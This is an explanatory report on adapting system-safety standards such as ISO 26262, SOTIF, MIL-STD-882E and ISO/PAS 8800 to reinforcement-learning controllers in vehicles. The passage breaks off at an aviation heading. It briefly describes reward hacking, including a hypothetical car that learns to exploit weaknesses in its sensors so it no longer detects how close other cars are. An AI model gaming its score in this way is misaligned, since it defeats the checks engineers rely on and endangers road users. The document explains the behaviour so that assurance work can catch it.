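# Tailoring safety-assurance activities for reinforcement-learning subsystems

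## Reinforcement learning and the vocabulary of system safety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Engineers have applied it to driving, robotics, energy management and medical treatment, largely because it can find good ways to control systems that nobody knows how to model or program by hand. System safety is an older discipline that combines engineering and management to identify how a product could hurt people or destroy property, reduce the risk, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Its standards developed around hardware and hand-written software. When part of a vehicle, aircraft or medical device is a learned controller, the project team must determine which of the usual safety activities still work and what to do about the others. Engineers call this tailoring,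 which means omitting, changing or replacing an activity that a standard requires and recording the reason.

### Agent, reward and policy

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe their interaction as a series of time steps. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives examples for a vehicle, where the state might consist of location, speed and direction, and the action might be to accelerate or brake. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. It can specify one action for each state or give each possible action a probability.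 In current systems the policy is usually a neural network with many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, gives a small example, a simulated wheeled vehicle trained to carry goods to a destination. The policy receives 48 readings from three rings of sixteen range sensors (one ring each for the destination, the unsafe zones and the obstacle) and outputs the speeds of the left and right wheels. The reward function, the numerical score that training maximises, gives the vehicle credit whenever it gets closer to its destination, a small penalty for each step inside an unsafe zone, and a penalty a hundred times larger for hitting the obstacle.

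The main difference from supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, is that nobody showed this vehicle a correct route. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that experts have supplied. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez recommend reinforcement learning for tasks where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not, such as chess. The drawback is that the designers state the wanted behaviour only indirectly, through the score, so a policy can score well by behaving in ways they did not want (reward hacking).

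A single reward matters little, because training aims at the total over time. Written out term by term, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez define is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the action at the start of a run, $r_1$ is the reward for the action one step later, and so on. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the runs that the policy $\pi$ might produce, weighted by their probability. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. The quantity to the right of "arg max" is the expected discounted return. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains $\gamma$ in terms of foresight, with a value near 1 making the agent weigh distant consequences and a value near 0 making it favor immediate reward. A driving agent with $\gamma$ close to 0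 would have no reason to slow down for a bend ten seconds away. The formula describes the goal of training, but in practice training produces a policy that scores well and is not guaranteed to be the best.

Nothing in the formula mentions safety. A designer can subtract a penalty for dangerous behaviour, as the York team did, but then the learner may trade danger against progress at whatever rate the penalty implies. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two apart. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of the exchange described above, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost function, which might charge 1 for each step in an unsafe zone, and a limit $\epsilon$. With $c_0$, $c_1$, $c_2$ and so on for the costs of successive steps, the learner still maximises the expected return, now subject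 to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2 c_2+\cdots\right]\le\epsilon$$

This limit restricts an average, so individual runs can exceed it. Without discounting, if the limit is 20 steps in an unsafe zone, a policy that spends no steps there on half of its runs and 40 on the other half meets the limit exactly. Discounting also gives later harm less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 200 counts for about 13% of a collision at the start, so the same limit tolerates roughly seven times as many collisions at step 200 as at the start, even though the people in the vehicle are hurt just as badly.

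Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez list stricter constraints, some on the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a threshold and others that must hold at every step. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions replacing the average cost with conditional value at risk, which is the average over only the worst few per cent of runs. These constraints are closer to how engineers write safety requirements, but they all concern the environment in which the agent trained. For physical systems, that is usually a simulator, because trial and error with a real car is expensive and dangerous.

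### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

When training ends, a team can freeze the policy by fixing its weights before release, so that the vehicle runs the same policy the team tested. Or the team can let the policy keep learning in service, so that its weights change a little with each day's operation.

A frozen policy may still behave variably. If it selects actions probabilistically, it can act differently in identical situations. If it has a memory of earlier observations, its reaction to the same obstacle can depend on what came before. But its rule for choosing actions does not change, so test results still describe the policy in the vehicle. Once a policy has updated itself on the road, earlier results describe a previous version.

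Judging from its procedures, most assurance guidance is written for policies that are frozen after training. In AMLAS-RL, the six-stage method that Imrie and colleagues propose for assuring a reinforcement-learning component, developers train a model, a separate team verifies it, and engineers then integrate it into the system. Verification and integration both take a finished model as input. The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, requires projects to give the government the system configuration supporting each formal risk-acceptance decision, to be kept for the life of the system. A policy that keeps learning departs from that configuration with its first update. In a 2018 paper that Imrie and colleagues discuss, Bragg and Habli argued that assurance methods built on deterministic behaviour are inadequate for adaptive systems using reinforcement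 learning. They proposed continuous monitoring and a safety argument that changes with the system, but their argument is high-level and has no stage-by-stage procedure like that of AMLAS-RL.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that systems in open environments will encounter situations their training did not include, and calls for an "outer loop" in which engineers collect data on those situations and retrain. As a middle course, the team can freeze the policy after each retraining and test it before release. The team then has to find out how much of the evidence for the old version still holds for the new one.

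### A braking function, from hazard to safety case

The vocabulary of system safety is easiest to learn from an example without machine learning, such as a function that automatically brakes a car when its sensors report an obstacle ahead.

The Department of Defense's standard defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event causing death, injury or damage. The braking function has at least two hazards. The car may fail to brake for a real obstacle, and it may brake hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind. People new to the field tend to overlook the second hazard.

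Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. MIL-STD-882E has four severity categories, from Negligible to Catastrophic, and probability levels from Frequent to Improbable, plus a level for eliminated hazards. A matrix assigns a risk level to each combination. Suppose a lorry could run into the back of the braking car and kill someone, which makes the severity Catastrophic. If the team judges this unlikely but possible in the life of one car, the probability is Remote and the matrix rates the risk Serious. If better sensors reduce the probability to Improbable, generally less than one in a million, the risk falls to Medium. It can fall no further unless the team eliminates the hazard or makes the mishap less severe.

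A safety requirement states what the function must do to keep the risk acceptable. For the first hazard, it might say that when an obstacle lies in the car's path, the function must command full braking within 0.3 seconds of detection (an illustrative figure). For the second, it might say that the function must never command hard braking when the path is clear. These requirements are in tension, since a function that brakes at the slightest sign of an obstacle will satisfy the first and violate the second.

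An integrity level sets how rigorous the work on a requirement must be. In road vehicles it is the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. The comparable measure for software in *MIL-STD-882E* is the level of rigor (LOR), which is the depth and breadth of analysis and verification that a software function's risk requires. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) has the team start from an identified hazard, judge how much control the software has over it, and combine that judgement with the severity of the mishap. Braking software that acts on its own, with no time for anyone or anything to intervene, falls in the category with the most control. In both schemes, a high level means that the team must do more rigorous work before claiming the finished function is safe, not that the function is safe.

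The National Academies describe verification as checking whether the team built the system correctly, and validation as checking whether it built the right system. Engineers verify the braking function by placing obstacles in front of the car and measuring whether the brake command comes within 0.3 seconds. They validate it by checking whether cars with this function avoid the collisions it is meant to prevent. The function could pass verification every time and still fail validation, for instance because 0.3 seconds is too slow on a wet road.

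All of this goes into the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. The top claim might be that the braking function is acceptably safe on dry and wet public roads up to 130 km/h. Narrower claims, one for each hazard, support the top claim, and test reports, analyses and reviews support the narrower claims. Because the stated environment is part of the claim, evidence from dry roads doesn't show that the function is safe on wet ones.

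### Three standards

ISO 26262 is the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions, such as a brake controller that freezes or a software fault that sends the wrong command. The work the standard requires depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL).

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from insufficient specification or performance when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, it applies when a radar works as designed but mistakes a steel bridge for a stationary lorry.

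MIL-STD-882E gives American defence programmes a procedure for finding, assessing and reducing hazards in hardware and software, from design to disposal. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the first amendment, dated 27 September 2023, as the current version. The standard is more general than the automotive standards. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises it for doing little to define specific mitigation strategies for each grade of risk, and shows how military projects can also draw on ISO 26262.

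### A learned policy in an ordinary safety process

Suppose the braking function is a learned, frozen policy, and the team responsible for it follows an ordinary safety process. The National Academies describe such a process in eight steps, from hazard analysis and risk assessment through requirements, design, verification and validation to monitoring and certification. The early steps carry over almost unchanged because they concern the car. Hard braking in front of a lorry is the same hazard whether a programmer wrote the controller or a training run produced it.

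The process becomes difficult to apply when it reaches the software itself. Traditional design gives each component a written functional specification, but the National Academies observe that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. A reinforcement-learning policy may lack even those, having only a reward function and a simulator to learn in. Requirements tracing, in which engineers link each software requirement to the code that fulfils it, is also difficult. The program that runs a neural network is short and generic. It reads the sensor values, combines them with the weights and outputs a brake command. The same code would run a policy that brakes perfectly or one that never brakes, so a reviewer can inspect every line and find no fault in either case. The difference lies in the weights, and an engineer usually cannot identify which weights implement the 0.3-second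 requirement.

The team also cannot argue that the weights fall outside the process, because MIL-STD-882E defines software as computer instructions together with computer data, which includes the weights. The National Academies say that code analysis, model checking and requirements tracing may not be sufficient for learned components, and expect interpretability (methods for explaining what a model has learned), measures of uncertainty and monitoring during operation to matter more. None of these directly replaces tracing a requirement to a line of code. So the team can tick an item on its checklist without learning anything about braking, but if it does something else instead, its assessor will want a reason.

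## What ISO 26262 and SOTIF assume, and where a learned policy departs from it

To give that reason, the team has to know what the activity is for and which properties of ordinary software it relies on. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, examined every software requirement in ISO 26262 for both. Their analysis covers the 2011 edition and only supervised learning, so only part of it carries over to a reinforcement-learning policy.

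### The chain of work in Part 6

ISO 26262 starts at the vehicle level, where the team analyses hazards, rates their risk and writes a top-level requirement, called a safety goal, to address each one. Each goal receives an ASIL. Engineers then refine the goal into requirements on functions, then on technical systems, and finally on hardware and software, and each requirement inherits the goal's ASIL. For example, if "the car must not brake hard on a clear road" is an ASIL C goal, then a software rule that two sensors must agree before hard braking is also an ASIL C requirement.

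Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers the software. The team specifies the software safety requirements, designs an architecture of components and their connections, and then designs and writes the units, the smallest pieces that engineers can develop and test separately. It then tests the units, integrates them, tests the combination and checks the complete embedded software against the safety requirements. Engineers draw this as a V, with the design steps down the left side and the tests up the right. At each step down, they verify that the more detailed description agrees with the one above it, so an assessor can trace a piece of code back to the hazard it helps to control.

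Salay and Czarnecki summarise ISO 26262 as resting on the principle that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the risk of software failure to an acceptable level. The standard does not require anyone to measure how often the software fails. Part 6 contains tables of methods, 83 by their count, and grades each method at each ASIL as highly recommended, recommended, or having no recommendation either way. In the error-handling table, graceful degradation (giving up less important functions to protect the vital ones) is recommended at ASIL A and B and highly recommended at C and D. Independent parallel redundancy, such as two dissimilar programs doing the same job side by side, has no recommendation either way at A or B, is recommended at C, and is highly recommended at D.

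Some teams treat the tables as checklists. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), a slide deck from the automotive engineering company HORIBA MIRA, criticises this "tick box" mentality and describes the standard as a framework for what a team must do, though not necessarily how.

### Which software methods carry over

Salay and Czarnecki restated each affected requirement, worked out what it would mean for a learned component, and judged whether it still applied. Most of the difficulties arise because the component lacks a specification (no rule captures exactly which camera images show a pedestrian) and because people can't interpret its weights. The table below groups the 83 methods by step and gives the judgment on each group.

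| Step in Part 6 | Methods | Verdict for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Coding guidelines | 8 | Mostly inapplicable, though low complexity and clear naming can make a model easier to interpret |
| Architecture | 27 | The ten methods for detecting and handling errors apply, some only as far as a partial specification reaches; no change proposed to the rest |
| Unit design and coding | 14 | The four kinds of notation apply; the ten design principles do not |
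| Unit verification | 8 | Generally applicable, but heavily dependent on making the model interpretable |
| Unit testing | 12 | Generally applicable; code-coverage measures need substitutes |
| Integration and final verification | 14 | No change proposed |

To measure how much damage the two obstacles do, Salay and Czarnecki calculated a score for verification methods and another for testing methods. At a given ASIL $a$, the score is

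$$S(a)=\frac{\sum_{m} C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_{m} R(m,a)}$$

The sums run over all methods $m$ of the given type. $C(m)$ is 1 if a team can still use the method and 0 otherwise. $R(m,a)$ is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one, so losing a highly recommended method counts twice as much. Averaged over the four ASILs, 50% of verification and 52% of testing remain for a component with a readable implementation but no specification. For a component with a specification but an unreadable implementation, the figures are 26% and 97%. Testing loses little in the second case because a tester needs only inputs, outputs and a statement of what is correct.

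A neural-network policy trained on a reward usually has both problems, a combination Salay and Czarnecki did not score. But a method that either problem rules out is still ruled out when both are present, so at most 26% of verification and 52% of testing still applies to the policy, unless the team can write at least a partial specification. The scores reflect the researchers' judgement of which methods a team could apply. They don't measure how many dangerous faults those methods would find.

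Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki looked at 34 techniques for software units in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) and found that about 40% had no meaning for a learned component. For example, the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose doesn't apply to a network, which has no variable names in that sense. They recommended that the standard state its requirements in terms of intent. The naming rule exists to prevent confusion that hides bugs, so the standard could ask for any accepted technique that makes an implementation clearer. A project team can tailor the standard in the same way, by recording the intent of each method it drops and showing that the substitute serves that intent. This won't always work, because some intents have no accepted substitute yet. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki found no generally accepted design principles for learned components to replace the ten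 that fail.

### What Salay and Czarnecki proposed instead

Their first new requirement is that, before any training, the team must check whether an ordinary program could meet the safety requirement and, if so, write one. They argue that detecting every pedestrian within ten metres needs machine learning because nobody can fully define a pedestrian, while detecting every obstacle within that distance does not. If one component has both kinds of requirement, they suggest splitting it. This is good advice for reinforcement learning too. A team may want a learned policy for merging into dense traffic, which is hard to program, but it can still program the car to brake for any object in its path.

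For the part that remains learned, the team writes the strongest partial specification it can, which limits the outputs without determining each one. If $F$ is the component and $F(I)$ its output for input $I$, the specification takes the form

$$\text{for every input } I:\quad I \text{ satisfies } \mathit{pre}\ \Rightarrow\ (I,F(I)) \text{ satisfies } \mathit{post}$$

For a braking policy, $\mathit{pre}$ might be "an object lies in the car's path within its stopping distance" and $\mathit{post}$ might be "the command is full braking". Unlike a set of examples, the statement covers every such input, including those that never came up in training. The team can use it to select test cases, check the trained network and monitor its output while the car is driving.

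Other proposals concern training and testing. The team should prefer the most interpretable model that can do the job and justify any other choice in the safety case. It should check whether the loss function, the quantity that supervised training minimises, represents safety adequately. For reinforcement learning, the same review would cover the reward function. The team should also find out why each test passed or failed, since a component can pass for the wrong reason. Salay and Czarnecki note that Part 6 treats every failed software test as serious at every ASIL, whereas a learned component normally fails some of its tests.

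Their requirements on data sets transfer less well. The team must specify a set of examples, collect it, check that it covers the input domain, and divide it into training, validation and testing portions. Reinforcement learning has no fixed data set, because the agent's interaction with its environment keeps generating new data (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021, *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems*). *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from an industrial working group with members from Airbus, Renault and the French railways, leaves this problem for later. It covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, which the group calls a reasonable first step towards certification.

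### The state of the third edition

The second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) is still current. ISO last reviewed and confirmed it in 2024.

A third edition is in preparation. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) said it needed updates for artificial intelligence and forecast no release before 2027. HORIBA MIRA gave the last quarter of 2027 as the likely date. At least one part has since reached the formal draft stage. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), which covers supporting processes such as configuration management, went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026. The draft's scope still excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken, and exempts systems already under development when the new edition appears. A team that starts work on a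 learned policy before the new edition appears can therefore plan around the 2018 edition, supplemented by ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) (ISO/PAS 8800).

### How SOTIF divides up scenarios

Because ISO 26262 excludes nominal performance, it does not cover a braking policy that fails to brake for a cyclist half hidden behind a parked van when nothing has malfunctioned. The introduction to the SOTIF standard explains that ISO 26262 assumes the intended functionality is safe and addresses faults that make the system deviate from it (ISO, 2022). SOTIF covers the cyclist case. The policy's poor handling of half-hidden cyclists is an insufficiency, and the parked van is a triggering condition, the standard's term for a circumstance that activates an insufficiency in the system. A table in the standard places the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms in SOTIF's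 scope.

SOTIF sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the team knows about them and whether the system behaves safely in them. An empty road in daylight is known and safe. The half-hidden cyclist is known and unsafe once a test has exposed the problem. A lorry carrying a large mirror might be unknown and unsafe, if nobody has thought of it and the policy would brake for the vehicle's own reflection. Many other situations that nobody has considered are unknown and safe. The team tries to shrink the two unsafe areas.

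*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), a safety case for a learned pedestrian-braking system, summarises the SOTIF procedure for known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Developers verify by testing that the system meets its requirements in the known scenarios. They also search for unknown ones and add any they find to the known set. If the remaining risk is too high, they modify the function and repeat the work. They stop when they judge the chance of an unknown hazardous scenario small enough. ISO suggests that a team might derive an acceptable accident rate per kilometre from traffic statistics and then set a validation target, such as an endurance run of a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

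This fits a learned policy better than Part 6 does, because the team can acknowledge that the policy sometimes performs badly, estimate the remaining risk and compare it with a criterion. But SOTIF gives less help with building the software. Salay and Czarnecki observed that it had no software-level requirements comparable to Part 6, and Tambon and colleagues noted that it lacked strict criteria for typical machine-learning problems, such as inputs unlike those seen in training. Both comments concern versions that preceded the 2022 standard.

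The SOTIF standard uses "driving policy" for the strategy and rules that define *acceptable* vehicle actions, whereas a reinforcement-learning policy is whatever the network does, acceptable or not. Anyone who confuses the two may end up using the network's own behaviour as the criterion for judging it. The standard is also not intended for existing functions with well-trusted design and test methods, such as dynamic stability control. A team that replaces a conventional stability controller with a learned one should not rely on this exclusion, because that trust was built on experience with the conventional controller.

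### The reward function stands in for a specification

Most of the difficulties so far affect any neural network. Reinforcement learning makes some of them worse and adds others, starting with the specification.

A reward function only penalises behaviour that a safety requirement would prohibit. In the York team's simulation, a collision carried the same penalty as a hundred steps in an unsafe zone. Leaving aside discounting and progress towards the destination, a route with 101 such steps therefore scores worse than a route with one collision and no unsafe steps, a trade-off no engineer would write into a safety requirement.

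Salay and colleagues describe a hypothetical car that is penalised for driving too close to others. It learns to avoid the penalty by exploiting weaknesses in its sensors so that it no longer detects how close it is. They attribute this behaviour to a fault in the reward function and conclude that ISO 26262 can accommodate it. ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but says that they need SOTIF's own measures. In practice, a team can distinguish ordinary faults from insufficiencies. If a programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus, the reward code has an ordinary fault. If the code calculates what its designers intended, but they forgot that the sensors are unreliable at close range, the specification is insufficient. This resembles ISO's example of an adaptive cruise control that follows too closely because its headway specification is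 incomplete.

The hazard analysis, the safety goals and their ASILs still apply in full. The team should derive its tests from them and not measure success by the reward, because a car that has learned to blind its own sensors will score very well on that measure. The reward function is conventional code that engineers can review, test and place under configuration control. The ISO 26262 process for establishing confidence in software tools is suitable for examining the simulator and the training program.

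### Safety belongs to sequences of actions

The partial specification above links one input to one output. That is natural for a component that labels images, but a driving policy acts many times a second, and each action affects what the next one can achieve.

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. If a stationary lorry is 90 metres ahead, the policy can wait up to half a second before braking and still avoid a collision. If the lorry is 70 metres ahead, full braking is the only correct output, so a test of that output would record a pass even though the car would still hit the lorry at about 28 km/h.

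Error rates are misleading for the same reason. Suppose the policy makes ten decisions a second, and two versions of it each wrongly withhold braking in ten decisions out of a thousand. A tester who counted errors per decision, as for an image classifier, would rate them equally good. One version makes each mistake in a different encounter, where it uses up at most 3 metres of the car's 15-metre margin, so the car always stops in time. The other makes all ten in a row as the car approaches the lorry, which uses up 30 metres, and the car hits the lorry at about 48 km/h.

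SOTIF is better suited to this than unit testing, since ISO defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes spanning a certain amount of time. Part 6's integration tests and interface requirements also remain useful, because a brake command that arrives late or in the wrong unit is dangerous whatever computed it. Range checks on single outputs are still worthwhile for catching nonsensical commands, though they miss sensible commands that come too late.

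### The policy changes the situations it meets

Delseny and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as "active acquisition", in which the system's actions determine the inputs it explores. Its actions continue to affect its inputs after training. A policy that leaves long gaps on the motorway will have more cars cut in ahead of it, and one that merges aggressively will make other drivers brake more often.

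Scenario statistics gathered under another driver can therefore be badly wrong for the policy. Suppose recordings of human drivers contain one tight cut-in per 1,000 kilometres, and the policy mishandles one in 10,000 of them. The team would predict one dangerous event per 10 million kilometres. If the policy leaves longer gaps that attract five times as many cut-ins, the true rate is one per 2 million kilometres, even though the policy handles each cut-in as well as the team believed. The error can also affect the ASIL, which depends partly on how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (exposure).

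Replaying recorded drives has a related flaw. When the policy brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recording continues as if it had not, and the policy then responds to a situation it would have avoided. Retraining raises the problem again, because the new version may drive differently enough to meet a different mix of scenarios.

Some statistics still hold because the policy has no influence on them, such as how often it rains or how icy roads become. The failure rates of a radar's electronic parts still come from conventional hardware analysis. Part 6 also requires the test environment to match the target environment as closely as possible and the team to analyse the differences. Salay and Czarnecki consider this even more important for learned components than for programs. For a driving policy, the target environment includes the reactions of other drivers. Configuration control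 should also record which driver or policy version produced each set of driving data.

### A network has no units to inspect

Part 6 of ISO 26262 relies on dividing software into small parts that people can understand. Salay and colleagues discuss the opposite extreme, a network that Bojarski and colleagues trained in 2016 to produce steering commands directly from raw sensor data. A conventional design would have separate components for detecting the lane and planning a path. This network has no such components, so an assessor cannot inspect lane detection separately.

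Researchers can sometimes identify parts of a network that seem to perform distinct functions. Salay and colleagues doubt that these parts can serve as software units, because the structure emerges in training and can change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data. It can change even when the data stay the same. An assessor who inspects one version may therefore learn little about the internal structure of the next. Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 permit machine learning only inside individual components, not for a whole system from sensor to actuator. A reinforcement-learning team can follow this advice by confining the policy to one decision, such as the target speed, and leaving perception and brake control to separate components.

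Engineers can treat the policy as a single large unit with a documented interface and apply much of Part 6 to the software around it. They can inspect the sensor drivers, check inputs and outputs, measure how much memory and time the network needs, and specify what the car does when the policy produces no output. They can also inject faults, for example by altering weights at random, and check whether the rest of the system detects them. A programmed safety component may carry some of the integrity requirement, subject to the standard's rules on ASIL decomposition. Configuration control must include the weights, the training code, the simulator version and the random seeds.

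### Code coverage and learned behaviour

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests exercise. Part 6 lists three measures for units. Statement coverage counts the statements that ran, and branch coverage counts the decision outcomes that occurred. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. In a hand-written braking program, an unexercised branch may be the one that handles wet roads, so a gap in coverage points the team to untested behaviour.

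The code that runs the York vehicle's network applies the same multiplications and additions to sensor readings whatever their values, so in a typical implementation a single set of readings runs every statement. Some networks also include a branch that replaces negative numbers with zero, but a few inputs will usually exercise both outcomes. The team can therefore report full statement and branch coverage whether the policy is good or bad.

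Researchers have proposed substitutes, including neuron coverage, which measures how many of the network's internal units the tests activate, and a version of MC/DC for networks. Salay and Czarnecki accept that such measures can serve the requirement's intent, but they present no evidence that tests with high neuron coverage uncover more instances of dangerous behaviour. Neuron coverage is also difficult to apply to a driving policy because it counts responses to individual inputs, while the collision with the lorry came from a sequence of ten decisions.

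Structural coverage is still worth measuring in the code that prepares the sensor readings, runs the network, limits its commands and takes over when it fails, because an untested branch there may hide a real fault. Requirements coverage, which Part 6 also demands, still applies wherever the team has managed to write requirements. If structural coverage is insufficient, Part 6 lets the team either add tests or give a rationale. A network reaches 100% so easily that this clause never applies, so the team has to raise the limits of structural coverage with its assessor unprompted.

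## What newer standards and guidance for AI say about reinforcement learning

Standards bodies have tried to fill some of these gaps with documents written for AI. A team with a reinforcement-learning policy needs to know whether each document is in force, whether it covers reinforcement learning, what work it requires, and what the team must still supply. The road-vehicle and general-purpose documents mostly cover reinforcement learning because they cover any kind of AI. The aviation documents have so far left it out. Only a guide from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club explains at any length what its requirements mean for a reinforcement-learning agent.

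### ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full international standard. ISO says it tailors or extends ISO 26262 and SOTIF for the AI parts of a vehicle. It adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions. Its treatment of insufficiencies builds on SOTIF and adds a causal model of how they arise, which the team uses to derive safety requirements and risk-reduction measures. Hazard analysis is done at the vehicle level, outside the specification's scope, so the team building a braking policy receives the hazards and ASILs as inputs.

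ISO/PAS 8800 is not restricted to particular AI methods or vehicle functions, so it covers reinforcement-learning policies. This matters most for policies that do not use information about traffic, because SOTIF is meant for functions whose safety depends on situational awareness derived from sensors and processing algorithms. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which is outside SOTIF but covered by ISO/PAS 8800. The same is true of a policy that regulates an engine or a battery from a few measurements. With only the older standards, its developers could have used ISO 26262 to address malfunctions, but neither standard would have covered a policy that runs exactly as trained but has learned the wrong behaviour.

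The specification's breadth limits its detail. ISO states that it covers the principles of established and well-understood classes of machine learning but does not focus on the details of any specific AI method, such as deep neural networks. No heading in its table of contents names reinforcement learning, while about ten pages cover deriving safety requirements for supervised learning and about fifteen cover data sets.

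The activities follow a safety life cycle for the AI system. The team derives AI safety requirements, selects the AI technology and architecture, prepares the data, verifies and validates the system, analyses its safety, and plans measures for operation. An assurance argument combines the results, and the team must keep it up to date while the vehicles are in service. The clause on operation covers collecting field data, evaluating the risk it reveals, and retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying the model. This process suits a team that freezes its policy between releases. The annexes include an analysis of the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning and a discussion of how to identify software units within systems based on neural networks. The problem of identifying these units led Salay and colleagues to recommend confining machine learning to single components.

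The data clause needs the most reworking. It covers the safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance of a data set. A reinforcement-learning team has no fixed data set, but it can apply the same steps to its simulator. For the braking policy, the safety analysis might identify a dangerous flaw in the simulator, such as tyres that grip a wet road as well as a dry one. The team would then require a realistic range of wet-road friction, build it into the simulator, verify that the code produces that range, and validate the simulated stopping distances against measurements from a test track. As part of maintenance, the team would repeat the measurements when the car gets different tyres. Since this substitution is the team's own, the team has to explain in the safety case why it serves the purpose of the original clause.

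Even with a good simulator, the team still has to examine how the control loop behaves. The National Academies say that reinforcement learning, especially with neural networks, can discover highly effective controllers for complex systems, but warn that relying on them may lead to unstable behaviour and crashes. A braking policy might brake hard, release the brake as the gap opens, and brake hard again as it closes. Each command could look reasonable for the readings that prompted it, so reviewing the training situations one by one would miss the oscillation. The team has to add a stability requirement and a way to check it.

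ISO considers it impossible to provide detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk, because applications vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. It concentrates instead on principles for a project-specific argument, so a team can't complete the clauses in order and treat the list as its safety case.

### From a technical report to requirements

Drones, industrial robots and medical pumps fall outside the automotive documents. For these, a team can turn to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), which ISO published jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). As a technical report, it gives information and guidance but sets no requirements. It covers three uses of AI, all of which can involve reinforcement learning. A learned policy may itself perform a safety function, such as emergency braking. A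 policy may instead control a machine that conventional software keeps safe, such as a warehouse robot whose speed a programmed limiter restricts near people. Or engineers may use learning only at design time, for instance to search for good settings for a hand-written controller. The product then contains no learned policy, and the team can examine the controller with ordinary methods.

TR 5469 also gives a way to classify AI systems by usage level and technology class before deciding how much of an existing standard to keep. According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, the usage level depends on the AI's task, and the technology class depends on the problem's complexity and on how well existing standards can demonstrate adequate safety for that technology. Class I covers AI for which ISO 26262 is sufficient.

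Two reinforcement-learning policies can belong in different classes even if the same learning method produced them, because the classification depends on the form of the finished policy. Suppose a policy chooses a braking level based on 20 bands of speed and 20 bands of distance, and stores its choices in a table. The table has only 400 entries, so an engineer can check every one against the stopping distance and correct any that are wrong. This policy could reasonably go in Class I. The York team's network, which takes 48 sensor readings, has no comparable set of entries to check.

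TS 22440, the technical specification meant to follow the report, will contain requirements. Simkin (2023), *AI and Functional Safety*, a set of slides from March 2023, already listed a technical specification as the report's continuation. Part 1 sets out the requirements, Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 provides examples of application. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute, describes Part 1 as for use alongside the applicable functional-safety standards, so a team would keep its sector's standard and add to it. The scope proposed by ISO/IEC covers all types of AI technology unless the document specifies otherwise, with specific details on machine learning, so reinforcement learning is included by default. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on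 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change considerably, so for now a team can borrow ideas from it but should not base a claim of conformity on it.

### UL 4600 and the argument for the whole product

The National Academies present UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, as a good example of how to develop safety cases. Developers build a detailed and evolving set of these cases, covering design decisions, risk assessments, testing procedures and mitigation strategies. The third edition, from 2023, added autonomous trucking.

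This approach easily accommodates reinforcement learning, because a claim about an autonomous lorry needs support however its software was developed. The requirement for an evolving case is also useful, because when the developer retrains the policy, every claim that relied on tests of the old version needs to be reviewed. The team must supply the method for producing the evidence, including the tests, the criteria for passing them and the reasons for trusting the simulator.

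### Aviation starts with supervised learning

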